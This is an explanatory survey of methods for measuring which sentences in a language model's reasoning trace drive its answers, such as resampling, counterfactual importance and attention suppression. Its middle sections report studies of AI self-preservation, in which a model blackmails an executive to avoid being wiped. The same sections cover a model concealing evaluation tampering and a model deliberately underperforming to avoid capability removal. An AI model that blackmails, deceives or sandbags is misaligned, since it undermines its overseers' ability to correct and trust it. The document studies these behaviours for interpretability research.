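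One question required GPT-3.5 to identify an actress born on June 19, 1972. Up to the 34th token, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. The model then wrote "Mia", beginning a false claim that Mia Sara was born on that date, and nearly all the probability shifted to her name. If it had written "Robin" there instead, the final answers would have been completely different. Other tokens that change the answer are harder to foresee. On a school arithmetic problem, the most likely answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis to add an unnecessary detail.

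Bigelow and colleagues analyzed 30 questions from each of seven tasks. A statistical test found at least one abrupt change in 63% of answers on a task about joining the last letters of names, 27% on school arithmetic and none on tracking coin flips. Even if each token has only a 1% chance of changing the outcome, a 150-token answer has just a 22% chance of containing no such change. By a similar calculation, Bigelow and colleagues estimated that the chance of completing an answer without a major shift is 13–33% on average, depending on the task. The experiment covered only GPT-3.5. Single tokens may matter less in the traces of reasoning models, which often go back and correct themselves.

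The analysis used about a million tokens for each answer, and the answers were short. For a 4,200-token trace, if each continuation is about as long as the text it replaces, sampling 30 continuations at every token would take roughly 265 million tokens, even with just one alternative per position. Sampling 100 continuations at every sentence would take about 30 million.

### Counterfactual importance

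Bogdan and colleagues published a sentence-level version in June 2025. Nobody can list every sentence a model might write at a given point, as Bigelow and colleagues did with tokens, so the method samples replacements and sorts them by meaning. To score sentence S at position i:

1. Keep the trace up to sentence i − 1 and let the model write the rest 100 times. Each rollout begins with some new sentence T and ends in an answer A′.
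2. Keep the trace up to and including S, and again let the model write the rest 100 times. Each of these rollouts ends in an answer A.
3. From the first set, discard the rollouts in which T means about the same as S.
4. Compute the KL divergence between the two distributions of answers.

In symbols, with ≉ meaning "differs in meaning from",

importance(S) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A) ].

For the third step, an embedding model converts each sentence into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and lower otherwise. Bogdan and colleagues count two sentences as different if their similarity is below 0.8, which was the median similarity between original sentences and their replacements. About half of replacements therefore count as different, though the share varies widely from sentence to sentence.

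Suppose 60 of the 100 replacements mean the same as S, and their rollouts reach a certain answer 90% of the time, as rollouts with S itself do. Rollouts from the other 40 reach it only 30% of the time, so the full set reaches it 66% of the time. Comparing that 66/34 split with 90/10 gives 0.21 nats. The filter removes those 60 replacements, and comparing the remaining 30/70 split with 90/10 gives 1.03 nats.

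The unfiltered score, which Bogdan and colleagues call resampling importance, is lower because most of the rollouts meant to lack the sentence contain an equivalent one. If equivalent sentences lead to the same answers, then apart from sampling noise the unfiltered score is at most the filtered score multiplied by the share of replacements that differ. In the example, that limit is 0.4 × 1.03 ≈ 0.41. The unfiltered score would therefore underestimate the importance of sentences that the model keeps rewriting in similar form, although Bogdan and colleagues write that it may overestimate it.

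Each batch of rollouts is used twice, because the rollouts that keep sentence 12 are also the ones that start without sentence 13. A trace of 144 sentences still requires about 14,500 rollouts. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* treats this amount of computation as the main obstacle to using resampling widely, and presents evidence that small probes can predict a sentence's importance from the model's internal activations.

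### Which kinds of sentences score highest

Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. They ran the model ten times on each of 1,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset and chose ten that it solved 25–75% of the time. On a problem that the model always solves, no sentence can change the answer much, so every score would be near zero. For each of the ten problems, they took one correct and one incorrect trace. They left out the sentences after the point where over 98% of rollouts gave the same answer.

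GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight categories. Calculations made up 33% of the sentences, recalled facts and formulas 20%, and plans 16%. Another 14% were "uncertainty management", the paper's term for expressing doubt or changing course, as in "Wait, I made a mistake earlier". The other four categories were restating the problem, checking earlier work, summarizing results and stating the final answer.

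Plans and uncertainty management had higher counterfactual importance on average than calculations or recalled facts. When Bogdan and colleagues scored the same traces with forced answers, also 100 per sentence, calculations scored highest. A sentence scores high under forced answers when it supplies a result. In a rollout, the model can still do a missing calculation a sentence or two later, whereas a new plan can change the reasoning that follows.

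The replacements fit this explanation. The model usually replaced a calculation with another calculation, often one that meant much the same. It more often replaced plans with sentences that had a different meaning and came from a variety of categories.

Position may account for part of the pattern. A sentence near the end of a trace can do little to change the answer, whatever its category. Statements of the final answer, which come last, had the lowest scores, while restatements of the problem, which come first, scored moderately high. The pattern also describes category averages, and individual sentences can differ from them. For example, "Let me compute each term" counts as a plan, but a model that has just written out a sum will probably compute the terms anyway.

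The ranking was similar for a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on the same ten problems. Du and colleagues found a different ranking for Qwen3-1.7B in its long-reasoning mode. They sorted steps into similar categories and counted how often each kind shifted the chance of the final answer by more than 0.1. In correct traces, calculations and uncertainty management were most often influential. Calculations may rank higher here because each step is a paragraph, which can combine a plan with its calculation, and because a model this small may be more likely to get a calculation wrong. In incorrect traces, statements of the final answer ranked highest, because the model sometimes settled on a wrong answer only when it stated one.

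Which kinds of sentences are influential also depends on the subject. *Understanding Reasoning with Thought Anchors and Probes* reports that in legal reasoning, the influential sentences mainly retrieved facts. A legal judgment may depend more on which facts the model brings up than on the order in which it plans to consider them.

### How many bits are in 66666?

Bogdan and colleagues illustrate their method with one correct trace, in which the model works out how many binary digits (bits) are needed to write the hexadecimal (base-16) number 66666. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four bits, so five digits would seem to need 20. But the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero doesn't count, so the correct answer is 19.

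The model first multiplies and concludes in sentence 11 that the number has 20 bits. Sentence 12 introduces a check, either by converting the number or by looking for a leading zero. In sentence 13, the model plans to calculate the decimal value and then find how many bits it requires. The value is 419,430, which lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, and the model reaches the answer of 19 bits in sentence 41.

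The share of rollouts ending in the correct answer fell steadily over sentences 6 to 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, which had the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. Sentence 12 raises the doubt and mentions the leading zero, but the model could still act on that doubt in several ways. Someone reading the text would probably have chosen sentence 12 as the most important. Bogdan and colleagues list five replacements for sentence 13, two of which led to the correct answer. In one, the model proposed converting the number to decimal first, and in the other, it proposed converting it step by step. The other three led to a wrong answer, even though in one of them the model wrote that the first digit is 0110 in binary, which includes the leading zero that makes the difference. Each replacement comes from a single rollout, so the list shows the variety of continuations but not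 how well each opening usually works.

The list also shows a difficulty with sorting sentences by meaning. The proposal to convert to decimal first restates sentence 13 in different words. If its similarity to sentence 13 falls below 0.8, the method counts it as having a different meaning, which makes sentence 13 seem less important than it is.

Forcing the model to answer at sentence 13 gives an accuracy of zero, since the only answer in the text at that point is 20. Measuring influence with forced answers would presumably point to sentence 41, where the model first states that the answer is 19 bits.

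Sentence 13 made the right answer, 19, much more likely, but the rollouts didn't all end in 19 until after sentence 73. After reaching 19, the model found that it conflicted with its earlier answer of 20 and repeated the whole decimal conversion. Sentence 71 was still a question about which answer was correct.

### The effect of one sentence on a later one

The same rollouts can show whether a sentence makes a particular later sentence F more likely. Bogdan and colleagues search each rollout for its closest match to F and count F as present if the similarity is at least 0.8. The effect of S on F is the difference between two rates:

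importance(S → F) = P(F appears, with S kept) − P(F appears, with S replaced by T | T ≉ S).

The value measures the total effect of S on F, and is positive if S makes F more likely and negative if S makes it less likely. To isolate direct effects, Bogdan and colleagues instead suppressed attention to S. The pseudocode in their appendix omits the condition that T differs from S. Following it would give smaller effects for sentences that the model tends to rewrite in similar form.

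In one incorrect trace, the model tries to work out how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers when a book's pages are numbered from 1 to 488. The trace's sentence-to-sentence effects include the following.

| Earlier sentence | Later sentence | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Plan to count the 4s in the units place | "Starting with the 4's." | +0.39 |
| Result: 187 − 98 = 89 | Decision to go through each step again | +0.17 |
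| Remark that 89 seems a large difference | Decision to go through each step again | +0.32 |
| Total for the 4s: 48 + 50 + 89 = 187 | Decision to recheck the 4s in the hundreds place | −0.22 |
| Decision to recheck the 4s in the hundreds place | Statement of the final answer | +0.41 |

The remark about the large difference did cause more checking. But the model's mistake was in the units place, where it had counted 48 fours instead of 49. Late in the trace, it rechecked the hundreds place, which was already right. The correct difference is 90. So a check can strongly affect the text that follows without correcting the answer.

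### Sampling error

With 100 rollouts in each condition and a probability near one half, the difference between two measured rates has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5/100 + 0.5 × 0.5/100) ≈ 0.07.

Two batches from the same starting point will therefore differ by more than 0.14 about one time in twenty. In a trace of 144 sentences where the model stayed near 50/50 throughout, about seven sentences would show a difference that large by chance. The standard error rises to about 0.09 when the filter keeps 50 of the replacement rollouts, and to 0.17 when it keeps ten. Bogdan and colleagues warn that scores become unreliable with fewer than about ten.

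The largest effects, such as the +0.39 and +0.41 in the page-number problem, far exceed this noise, but others do not. Bogdan and colleagues describe four earlier sentences as having a sizeable influence on one expression of doubt in the same trace, with effects of 0.06 to 0.12. Even if the doubt appears in only about 10% of rollouts, the standard error is 0.04. The trace also has about 4,000 pairs of sentences, so some pairs will show effects of this size by chance.

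Reusing rollouts makes the errors in different scores correlated. If the batch that follows sentence 12 happens to contain unusually many correct answers, both sentence 12 and sentence 13 will look important, because each score compares that batch with a neighbouring one. The same pair of batches is also used to estimate a sentence's effect on every later sentence, so if one batch happens to contain more rollouts with long checks, all the later checking sentences will appear to depend on that one earlier sentence.

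Du and colleagues calculate how large an effect must be for a test on a single step to detect it. With 50 rollouts at each cut, a probability near one half has to shift by about 0.28 for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. By the same formula, 100 rollouts would give that chance of detecting a shift of about 0.20, and a shift of 0.1 would require about 392.

They avoid most of this computation by pooling rollouts from neighbouring cuts. Their method assumes that the chance of reaching the trace's final answer stays level for a stretch of steps and then jumps. It can therefore use all the rollouts on either side of a suspected jump, so 25 steps with 50 rollouts each provide 1,250 rollouts for the estimate. But the chance sometimes rises gradually. In simulations where it rose evenly over five steps, the method attributed the change to a single step 81% of the time. Du and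 colleagues estimate that gradual rises like this appear in at most 4–13% of their traces when they score steps by the trace's own final answer.

### Objections to the KL score

Sampling error affects any measure based on rollouts, but it causes extra trouble for KL divergence. The estimate can't be negative, so noise pushes it upwards on average. For two samples of sizes n and m from the same distribution over K answers, the expected score is roughly

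(K − 1)/2 × (1/n + 1/m),

when the true value is zero. With two possible answers and 100 rollouts in each condition, that is 0.01 nats, which hardly matters. With six answers it is 0.05, about the score of a real shift from 50% to 65% between two answers. If the filter leaves only ten rollouts, the false score for six answers approaches 0.3. The formula also gives infinity whenever an answer appears without the sentence but never with it. Any program that computes the score has to adjust for zero counts, and the result depends partly on how it does so.

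This upward bias probably does not explain why plans score higher than calculations. The model tends to rewrite calculations in similar form, so the filter leaves fewer rollouts for them, and the bias should raise their scores more than it raises those of plans.

Du and colleagues object that the KL score has no sign and is sensitive to shifts among irrelevant answers, and more rollouts would not fix either fault. In the hexadecimal problem, only a separate plot of the rollouts' accuracy shows that accuracy falls before sentence 13 and recovers at that sentence.

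KL divergence can be large even when a sentence only shifts probability among wrong answers. Suppose half the rollouts give the correct answer, 19, with or without a certain sentence. Without the sentence, 40% give 20 and 10% give 18, and including it reverses those two shares. The KL divergence is 0.42 nats, nearly as much as for a change from 50/50 to 90/10. Whether this shift matters depends on the question. Someone trying to explain why a trace ended in 20 would want to know about it, and could use the advantage for 20, which is −0.3 if the split without the sentence describes the average continuation.

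Du and colleagues also object to the filter. When the model is nearly deterministic at some point, almost every replacement means the same as the original, so few rollouts remain for comparison. In the bottles problem, for example, a model that has just written its plan might calculate 37 × 48 next in 97 of 100 rollouts. The rate calculated from the other three can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%.

Du and colleagues' preferred measure, advantage, has no filter. They prove how it relates to a filtered comparison. Let π be the probability that the model writes the step anyway, Q the chance of the chosen answer after the step, and Q′ the average chance after any other step. The average continuation succeeds with probability πQ + (1 − π)Q′, so

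advantage = Q − [πQ + (1 − π)Q′] = (1 − π)(Q − Q′).

In the earlier example with 60 equivalent replacements, Q is 0.9, Q′ is 0.3 and π is 0.6. The advantage is 0.24, while the filtered difference is 0.6. As π approaches 1, the advantage shrinks to zero even if a different step would have been disastrous. The filtered difference stays large in that case, but becomes very hard to estimate. Du and colleagues did not test the filtered difference because the test requires deciding when two differently worded steps count as the same.

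Bigelow and colleagues partly avoided the shortage of rollouts by giving every listed token 30 continuations regardless of its probability, so an alternative with a 5% chance received as many as one with a 50% chance. An experimenter could do something similar with sentences by generating replacements until enough differ in meaning, and only then completing the rollouts. This would take little extra compute, because most of the discarded text would be single sentences.

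Regenerating the reasoning from a chosen sentence does not guarantee that the original idea stays out of the rollout. *Thought Branches* points out that a model often writes an idea again later after resampling removes it from one sentence. Counterfactual importance then understates how much the answer depends on the idea.

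## Removing an idea that the model keeps restating

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues address this problem in *Thought Branches*, published in October 2025 and presented at ICLR 2026. Each time the model restates the idea, they cut the trace there and let the model continue. They record how often the idea comes back and how the outcome changes once it no longer does.

### Resilience and the stricter score

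To measure how persistent a sentence S is, Macar and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Cut the trace just before S and let the model write the rest.
2. Find the new sentence closest in meaning to S, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings.
3. If the similarity is above a threshold, the idea has returned. Add one to the count, cut just before that sentence, and let the model continue again.
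4. Stop when no new sentence passes the threshold, or after a maximum number of rounds.

The final count is the sentence's resilience. If the model restates a plan twice and then drops it, removing the plan takes three cuts, and its resilience is 2. The threshold is the median similarity, as in ordinary counterfactual importance.

Resilience partly depends on a sentence's position in the trace, because a longer continuation has more chances of an accidental match. If each unrelated sentence had a 5% chance of passing the threshold, at least one would pass in 92% of 50-sentence continuations but in 23% of 5-sentence ones. An idea near the start of a trace can therefore seem more persistent than the same idea would near the end. The procedure also cuts at the closest match rather than the first, so a looser restatement can remain in the text before the cut.

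Ordinary counterfactual importance only requires the sentence that replaces S, at position i, to differ from it in meaning. The stricter version, which Macar and colleagues call counterfactual++ importance, requires every later sentence to differ from S as well:

importance++(S) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ S for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ].

Here Tⱼ is the sentence the model writes at position j, and A and A′ are the outcomes with and without S.

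Suppose a model makes a threat in 90% of rollouts that contain a certain plan. After the plan is replaced once, the model writes it again in 75% of rollouts. It makes the threat in 90% of those rollouts and 20% of the rest, or 72.5% overall, which gives an ordinary score of 0.12 nats. Counting only the rollouts where the plan never returns raises the score to 1.36 nats.

### The blackmail experiment

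Macar and colleagues applied both measures to a scenario that Anthropic researchers devised. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant that handles email at a consulting firm. Alex learns from the emails that Kyle Johnson, the new chief technology officer, is having an affair and will wipe Alex at 5 p.m., seven minutes after the session begins. In some traces the model writes sentences such as "My primary goal is survival" and then threatens to expose the affair unless Johnson cancels the wipe.

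The experiment covered DeepSeek-R1-0528, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra and two Qwen models. For each model, Macar and colleagues generated 20 traces that led to blackmail and sampled 100 rollouts per sentence. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the responses into six categories, from acceptance of the shutdown to explicit blackmail. It also labelled each sentence by its function, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage, planning or expressing self-preservation.

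Self-preservation statements had the lowest resilience in all four models and usually disappeared after one to four rounds. Their stricter importance score was only about 0.001 to 0.003 nats. With two outcomes, a shift in one outcome's probability from 50% to 52–54% would give a score in that range. Plans scored higher. This difference appeared only when Macar and colleagues removed the restatements; under ordinary counterfactual importance, all the categories scored about the same.

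The self-preservation scores are surprisingly low even for sentences with no effect. With six outcomes and 100 rollouts in each condition, sampling noise alone would normally produce an average score of about 0.05. Scores of 0.003 are possible if Macar and colleagues pooled many rollouts, or if nearly all the rollouts at those points ended the same way. In the second case, the scores would be low partly because the outcome was already settled by the time the model mentioned survival.

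The labelling rules strengthen this finding. GPT-4.1-mini was instructed to label any plan that emphasized survival as self-preservation rather than as a plan, so such plans would have raised the self-preservation score if they had driven the blackmail.

The higher score for plans is more questionable. A model that is going to blackmail someone usually writes a plan for it, so rollouts without a plan are mostly ones where the model has chosen to do something else. The absence of a plan may therefore be a result of that choice instead of its cause.

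How much this matters depends on what happens to the rollouts where the plan returns. In the invented example, discarding them leaves a threat rate of 20%. Suppose we instead cut the plan from those rollouts each time it returns, and the model still makes the threat in 60% of them by some other route. The overall rate is then 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%, which is a better estimate of the effect of removing the plan than 20%. Macar and colleagues do cut repeatedly, which reduces the bias, but their score leaves out rollouts in which the idea was still present at the end.

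If models that accept the shutdown write less about survival, the same bias would inflate the self-preservation score, so it can't easily explain why that score is so low.

### What the experiment shows about motive

These results are evidence against the explanation that the model resorts to blackmail because it writes that it must survive. They don't rule out a survival motive, because removing sentences about survival from the trace leaves the prompt unchanged. The prompt still contains the emails about the wipe and an instruction to consider what the situation means for the model's ability to pursue its goals. It may lead the model both to write about survival and to make the threat.

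Macar and colleagues also inserted self-preservation statements into traces and found almost no change in the rate of blackmail. But if those traces were already likely to end in blackmail, the rate had little room to rise.

They describe the result as a null finding, not as definitive evidence about self-preservation, because a model's internal representations may differ from what it writes. But they consider it informative, since a model reasoning about a complex situation often has to write down its goals and conclusions to use them. That argument is stronger for a plan with several parts than for a simple goal that the prompt already suggests.

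Changing the prompt can provide another kind of evidence. In *Why did my model do that?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues (2026) investigated a case where DeepSeek R1 concealed that someone had tampered with an evaluation. They concluded that R1's motive was consistency with what it took to be its own earlier behaviour. A reader's comment on their post cites the main figures. R1 was deceptive in 46.9% of runs when a previous instance of the model had done the tampering, but in only 7.4% when a whistleblowing developer had done it. Resampling to remove sentences about R1's identity lowered the first rate only to 33%. Changing who did the tampering may have altered more than R1's sense of identity, but the comparison suggests that a motive can have a larger effect than the sentences that express it.

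Prompt changes can also mislead researchers. Singh and colleagues found two changes that stopped OpenAI's o3 from deliberately underperforming on a test, and attributed its behaviour entirely to confusion about what the user wanted. A researcher who had studied the same behaviour replied with results from many more prompts, in which o3 underperformed when a high score would block its deployment or lead developers to remove its abilities, but not when a high score had unrelated consequences. Singh and colleagues said they regretted wording their conclusion so strongly.

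### Inserting a sentence by hand or by resampling

Many experimenters insert a sentence, such as an expression of doubt, to see whether it changes the outcome. Macar and colleagues argue that this underestimates the influence of reasoning when the model wouldn't have written the sentence itself. They tested this in the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing. The sentences they inserted raised doubts, ethical concerns, possible consequences or alternatives, or called for a pause or a rethink.

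Some sentences were handwritten, some came from other models' traces, and some came from the same model's traces in a different context. For the on-policy version, Macar and colleagues had the model write many candidate sentences at the insertion point and kept those closest to the intended meaning, again judged by embeddings.

Resampled sentences affected the final decision much more than the three off-policy kinds, whose effects were mostly near zero. For some targets, resampled sentences eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing entirely. The pattern was similar whether Macar and colleagues inserted sentences at the most influential points or at random points.

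They also examined the 128 characters before and after each insertion to see whether the model changed its plan, acknowledged the sentence without changing course, or ignored it. The table gives the share of insertions that had no effect, then the share that changed the plan. The model acknowledged the rest without changing course.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Competition mathematics |
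|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5%, 64.7% | 14.0%, 78.5% | 9.2%, 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1%, 64.2% | 25.7%, 70.5% | 24.2%, 49.9% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6%, 62.0% | 17.8%, 77.8% | 22.5%, 48.6% |
| Resampled | 11.4%, 67.4% | 7.1%, 87.4% | 32.3%, 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the immediate plan almost as often as resampled ones but had much less effect on the decision. In their conference slides for *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues suggest that off-policy text triggers error correction, so the model ignores or overwrites it. That would fit a brief change of plan followed by a return to the original one.

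In mathematics, by contrast, resampled sentences were the most likely to have no local effect, and handwritten ones changed the plan most often. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. At the least, their claim about handwritten edits does not hold equally well for every kind of task.

Error correction also can't depend on who wrote the inserted sentence, because a language model has no record of where its text came from. If the trace up to the insertion point and the inserted sentence are the same, the probability of each continuation is the same whether a person or the model wrote the sentence. The larger effect of resampled sentences must therefore come from their wording or from where they appear.

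Choosing sentences by meaning can affect both. A resampled sentence tends to address what the model has just written. In one of the paper's examples, the model considers that Johnson's lover might have his passcode, and the resampled sentence is "However, that's speculative." A handwritten counterpart is "Actually, I'm not sure about this." The resampled sentence objects to a specific idea, and it might be just as effective if a person had written it.

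The points could differ because a model that is set on blackmail may seldom express doubt, however often one resamples. Suitable candidates will be easiest to find where the model is already wavering, and there a single sentence may be enough to change its decision. If the comparison leaves out points without suitable candidates, the resampled sentences will be in traces that are easier to change. Researchers could remove this bias by comparing all four kinds of sentence at the same points, using only those where the model had produced a suitable candidate.

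If the choice of a sentence depends only on that sentence and not on what follows, the rollouts after it are a fair sample of its consequences. Selecting by meaning therefore does not by itself bias the estimate for that sentence, but it is difficult to attribute the larger effect to the sentence being on-policy.

Macar and colleagues also gave an AI agent access to log probabilities so that it could write sentences the model was more likely to produce. The agent's sentences still had less effect than resampled ones. They infer that matching the model's distribution matters more than the raw probability of the tokens. But if the agent did find likely sentences, those sentences were on-policy by the paper's definition, and a difference in content or placement would explain the result better.

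The experiments show that a generic handwritten sentence can have little effect on a decision that a more fitting sentence would change. If a researcher inserts "I'm not sure" and sees no change, doubt may still influence the model.

### Transplanting a trace into a prompt without the hint

Some influences never appear as a sentence in the trace, so researchers can't study them by removing a sentence. To study one such influence, Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong answer. They ran each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it, and kept 40 questions where the hint increased how often the model chose that answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each of these questions, they chose a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

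They then transplanted each trace into a prompt without the hint. They gave the model the plain question followed by the first sentence of the hinted trace and sampled 100 completions, then repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end. Because the hint is gone from the prompt, it can affect these completions only through the text it helped to shape.

*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a post about an earlier version of the experiment, illustrates the calculation with a 30-sentence trace. If the model gives the hinted answer 10% of the time from the plain question and 30% of the time after the first eight transplanted sentences, those sentences have raised the rate by 20 percentage points.

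In most traces, the share of hinted answers rose gradually from sentence to sentence. The post suggests that a hint might raise the chance of a sentence supporting the hinted answer from, say, 5% to 10%. Over 20 opportunities, that would raise the chance of at least one such sentence from 64% to 88%. When influence accumulates like this, every sentence can have a low importance score even though the sentences together determine the answer.

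The rise alone does not show that the hint was responsible. Macar and colleagues chose traces that ended in the hinted answer, and the more of almost any trace a model is given, the more often it will reach that trace's answer. *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning* reports an independent rerun on two smaller models. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, transplanting the hinted traces raised the share of hinted answers from 30% to 93%. Transplanting correct traces written without a hint raised the share of correct answers almost as much, from 33% to 91%. The rerun also found that the 47 entries in the original problem set included only 38 different questions.

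Comparing the hinted and unhinted text gives better evidence that the hint influenced the reasoning. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted traces, which suggests the model was less inclined to reconsider. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* reports that the sentences that most raised the share of hinted answers also tended to be those whose probability the hint affected most. The bias was hard to see from the text. In informal tests, frontier models often accepted the flawed reasoning even when they could easily answer the question on their own.

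Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", as opposed to a justification for an answer the model has already chosen. They point out that hints usually fail to change a model's answer, which would be odd if the model just adopted the hinted answer and argued for it. But the traces they transplanted come from cases where the hint did change the answer. Some of those traces could still be justifications, since a model arguing for a fixed answer might also build its case gradually.

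### Small effects across many traces

Macar and colleagues used a form of resampling that takes less compute to study how Qwen3-8B decides whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job. They used eight resumes and gave each one four names, stereotypically male or female and Black or white. For each pairing of resume and name, they generated 500 traces and sampled one rollout from each sentence. They grouped similar sentences into clusters and averaged the change in the rate of "yes" decisions after the sentences in each cluster.

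The sentence "But the question is whether to interview" and its close variants had some of the largest positive effects, up to 7.5 percentage points. Sentences such as "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a "no" 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision.

The smaller effects are less reliable. With one rollout on either side of each sentence, a cluster of 2,000 sentences would have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. This may be why the results on seniority look inconsistent. The paper reports that describing a candidate as overqualified encouraged rejection, but the sentence "So maybe he's overqualified" raised the "yes" rate by 1.0 to 1.3 points for four of the eight resumes.

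Sentences that were more common for Black women than for white men also tended to have more positive effects (r = 0.25). In a separate regression, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the names' effect, but this mediation was statistically significant for only five of the eight resumes.

### When the edit changes how the model works

An edit can also give misleading results by changing how the model processes the trace. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026), Kang's master's project at Brown University, tested this with GPT-OSS-20B on sums of two three-digit numbers. It used 256 constructed traces in a fixed format based on the model's usual reasoning. The trace for 111 + 435, for example, contains "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541".

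They changed the second 511 to 611 and checked whether the model then wrote 641. At this step, the model gave the number implied by the edit in only 21.1% of cases, and in only 9.4% when they changed just the first 511. When they changed both copies, it followed the edit every time. The model evidently used the number, but when the two copies disagreed it usually relied on something else, perhaps the original sum.

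To test whether the edit changed where the model got its information, Kang and colleagues recorded the model's attention weights on 20 other addition problems without edits. They then forced the model to use those weights while it processed the edited traces. The share of answers that followed the edit rose from 21.1% to 73.3%. With weights recorded from edited versions of the 20 problems, the share was 14.7%, so imposing another problem's weights was not enough to cause the rise.

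In another test, Kang and colleagues used activation patching to change the number at a single layer instead of in the text. The model mostly followed changes made in the middle layers, but not those made in the earliest ones. They infer that the early layers detect that something is wrong and that the model then shifts its attention away from the edited number. They conclude that a step can be part of the computation in an ordinary trace and lose that role when someone edits it.

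The evidence comes mainly from this one step of a task that the model may be able to do without written reasoning. The pattern was less clear at most other steps. At the step where the model copies the sum into its closing line, both sets of imposed weights made it follow the edit less often. Imposing weights also puts the model in a state it would not normally be in, so the 73.3% does not measure how much it relies on the number in an unedited trace.

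Alternatively, the model may always follow the same rule, using a number when its copies agree and relying on other information when they don't. In either case, altering a single number, as the True Thinking Score does, can make a step look unimportant even though the model relies on it in the original trace. Resampling avoids this problem, but it can't show whether the model used a particular number in the original trace.

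## Blocking attention to a sentence

Researchers can use attention to study the trace a model wrote without changing its text. They can observe which sentences receive the most attention weight, or block attention to a sentence. Bogdan and colleagues did both with the twenty mathematics traces they had used for resampling.

### Heads that concentrate on a few sentences

R1-Distill-Qwen-14B has 1,920 attention heads, 40 in each of its 48 layers. Bogdan and colleagues suspected that some of them single out important sentences. For each head and each trace, they:

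1. Average the token-to-token attention weights into a matrix with one entry for each pair of sentences.
2. For each sentence, average the attention it receives from later sentences at least four sentences away.
3. Compute the kurtosis of these averages across the trace.

Kurtosis is the average fourth power of each value's distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. It is high when a few values lie far from the rest. In a trace of 100 sentences, a head that divides its attention equally among 50 of them has a kurtosis of 1. The kurtosis is about 8 if the head divides its attention equally among ten sentences, and 98 if it attends to only one. Bogdan and colleagues call the heads with the highest average kurtosis receiver heads, and the sentences these heads concentrate on broadcasting sentences.

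Kurtosis does not measure how much extra attention a sentence gets. A head that gives one sentence 10% more attention than each of the other 99 also scores 98, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference. The highest possible score also depends on the number of sentences, and is about 18 for a trace of 20 sentences.

A head's kurtosis is fairly stable from problem to problem. When Bogdan and colleagues split the problems into two halves, the heads' kurtosis values in the two halves correlated at r = 0.67. The top 16 heads also tended to attend to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs of heads. But randomly chosen heads correlated at 0.45, so much of this agreement isn't specific to receiver heads.

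These heads attended most to plans, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks, and little to calculations. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) identifies a trace's key sentences from this attention alone.

The score has several biases that make this risky. A token's attention weights sum to one, so a sentence late in the trace shares that total with more earlier sentences. Tokens also tend to attend more to recent text, which favours late sentences. Bogdan and colleagues found no evidence that these biases invalidated their results, but they corrected for them only by leaving out nearby sentences. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) warns of another bias, that a longer passage can collect more total attention simply because it is longer. Averaging over tokens avoids that problem, but can hide heavy attention to a single number in a long sentence.

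It is unclear whether receiver heads are specific to reasoning models. Bogdan and colleagues found that the most-attended sentences received 1.8 times as much attention from the top heads in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B as in the base model, but they found no such difference for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. *Thought Anchors in Reasoning vs Non-Reasoning Models* (2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Thinking with Gemma-3-4B-IT on school arithmetic. High-kurtosis heads appeared mostly in the later layers of the Qwen model and the early layers of Gemma. But the two models differ in many other ways, and the paper did not match their traces for length.

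The location of the heads is uncertain even for a single model. JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz found them concentrated in layers 19–31 of R1-Distill-Llama-8B when it reasoned about legal cases. They describe this as consistent with the original findings, but Bogdan and colleagues had found the late-layer pattern only in the Qwen model.

### Removing the heads

To test whether receiver heads matter, Bogdan and colleagues disabled them and had the model solve 32 math problems, 16 times each. For comparison, they disabled equal numbers of other heads in the same layers.

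| Heads disabled | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Disabling 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. Disabling 512 receiver heads caused a significantly larger loss than disabling 512 other heads (p = 0.02), but disabling the other heads still caused about three quarters as much loss. The experiment suggests that receiver heads are somewhat more important than others. It doesn't show that the model failed because it could no longer draw on the broadcasting sentences, since receiver heads may have other functions.

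A small follow-up posted on a forum tested whether disabling 20 receiver heads changes which sentences have high counterfactual importance. On one problem, disabling the receiver heads roughly doubled the importance of plans and lowered that of calculations, while disabling 20 random heads lowered the importance of most sentence categories. This evidence is weak because the experimenter used only 12 rollouts, which gives a difference between two rates near one half a standard error of about 0.20. The post is also inconsistent about which category was the exception when random heads were disabled.

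### Suppressing attention to one sentence

Blocking attention relies on the softmax function, which turns a head's raw attention scores into weights. If an experimenter sets the score for a token to minus infinity, its weight becomes zero, and the weights of the other tokens rise so that they still sum to one.

How much this blocks depends on which later tokens it covers. *CASE* (2026) analyses a setup in which only the tokens of the answer are prevented from attending to an instruction. The instruction can still influence the answer, because the tokens of the chain of thought have already taken in information from it. Bogdan and colleagues close this route by blocking attention from every later token, in all layers and heads:

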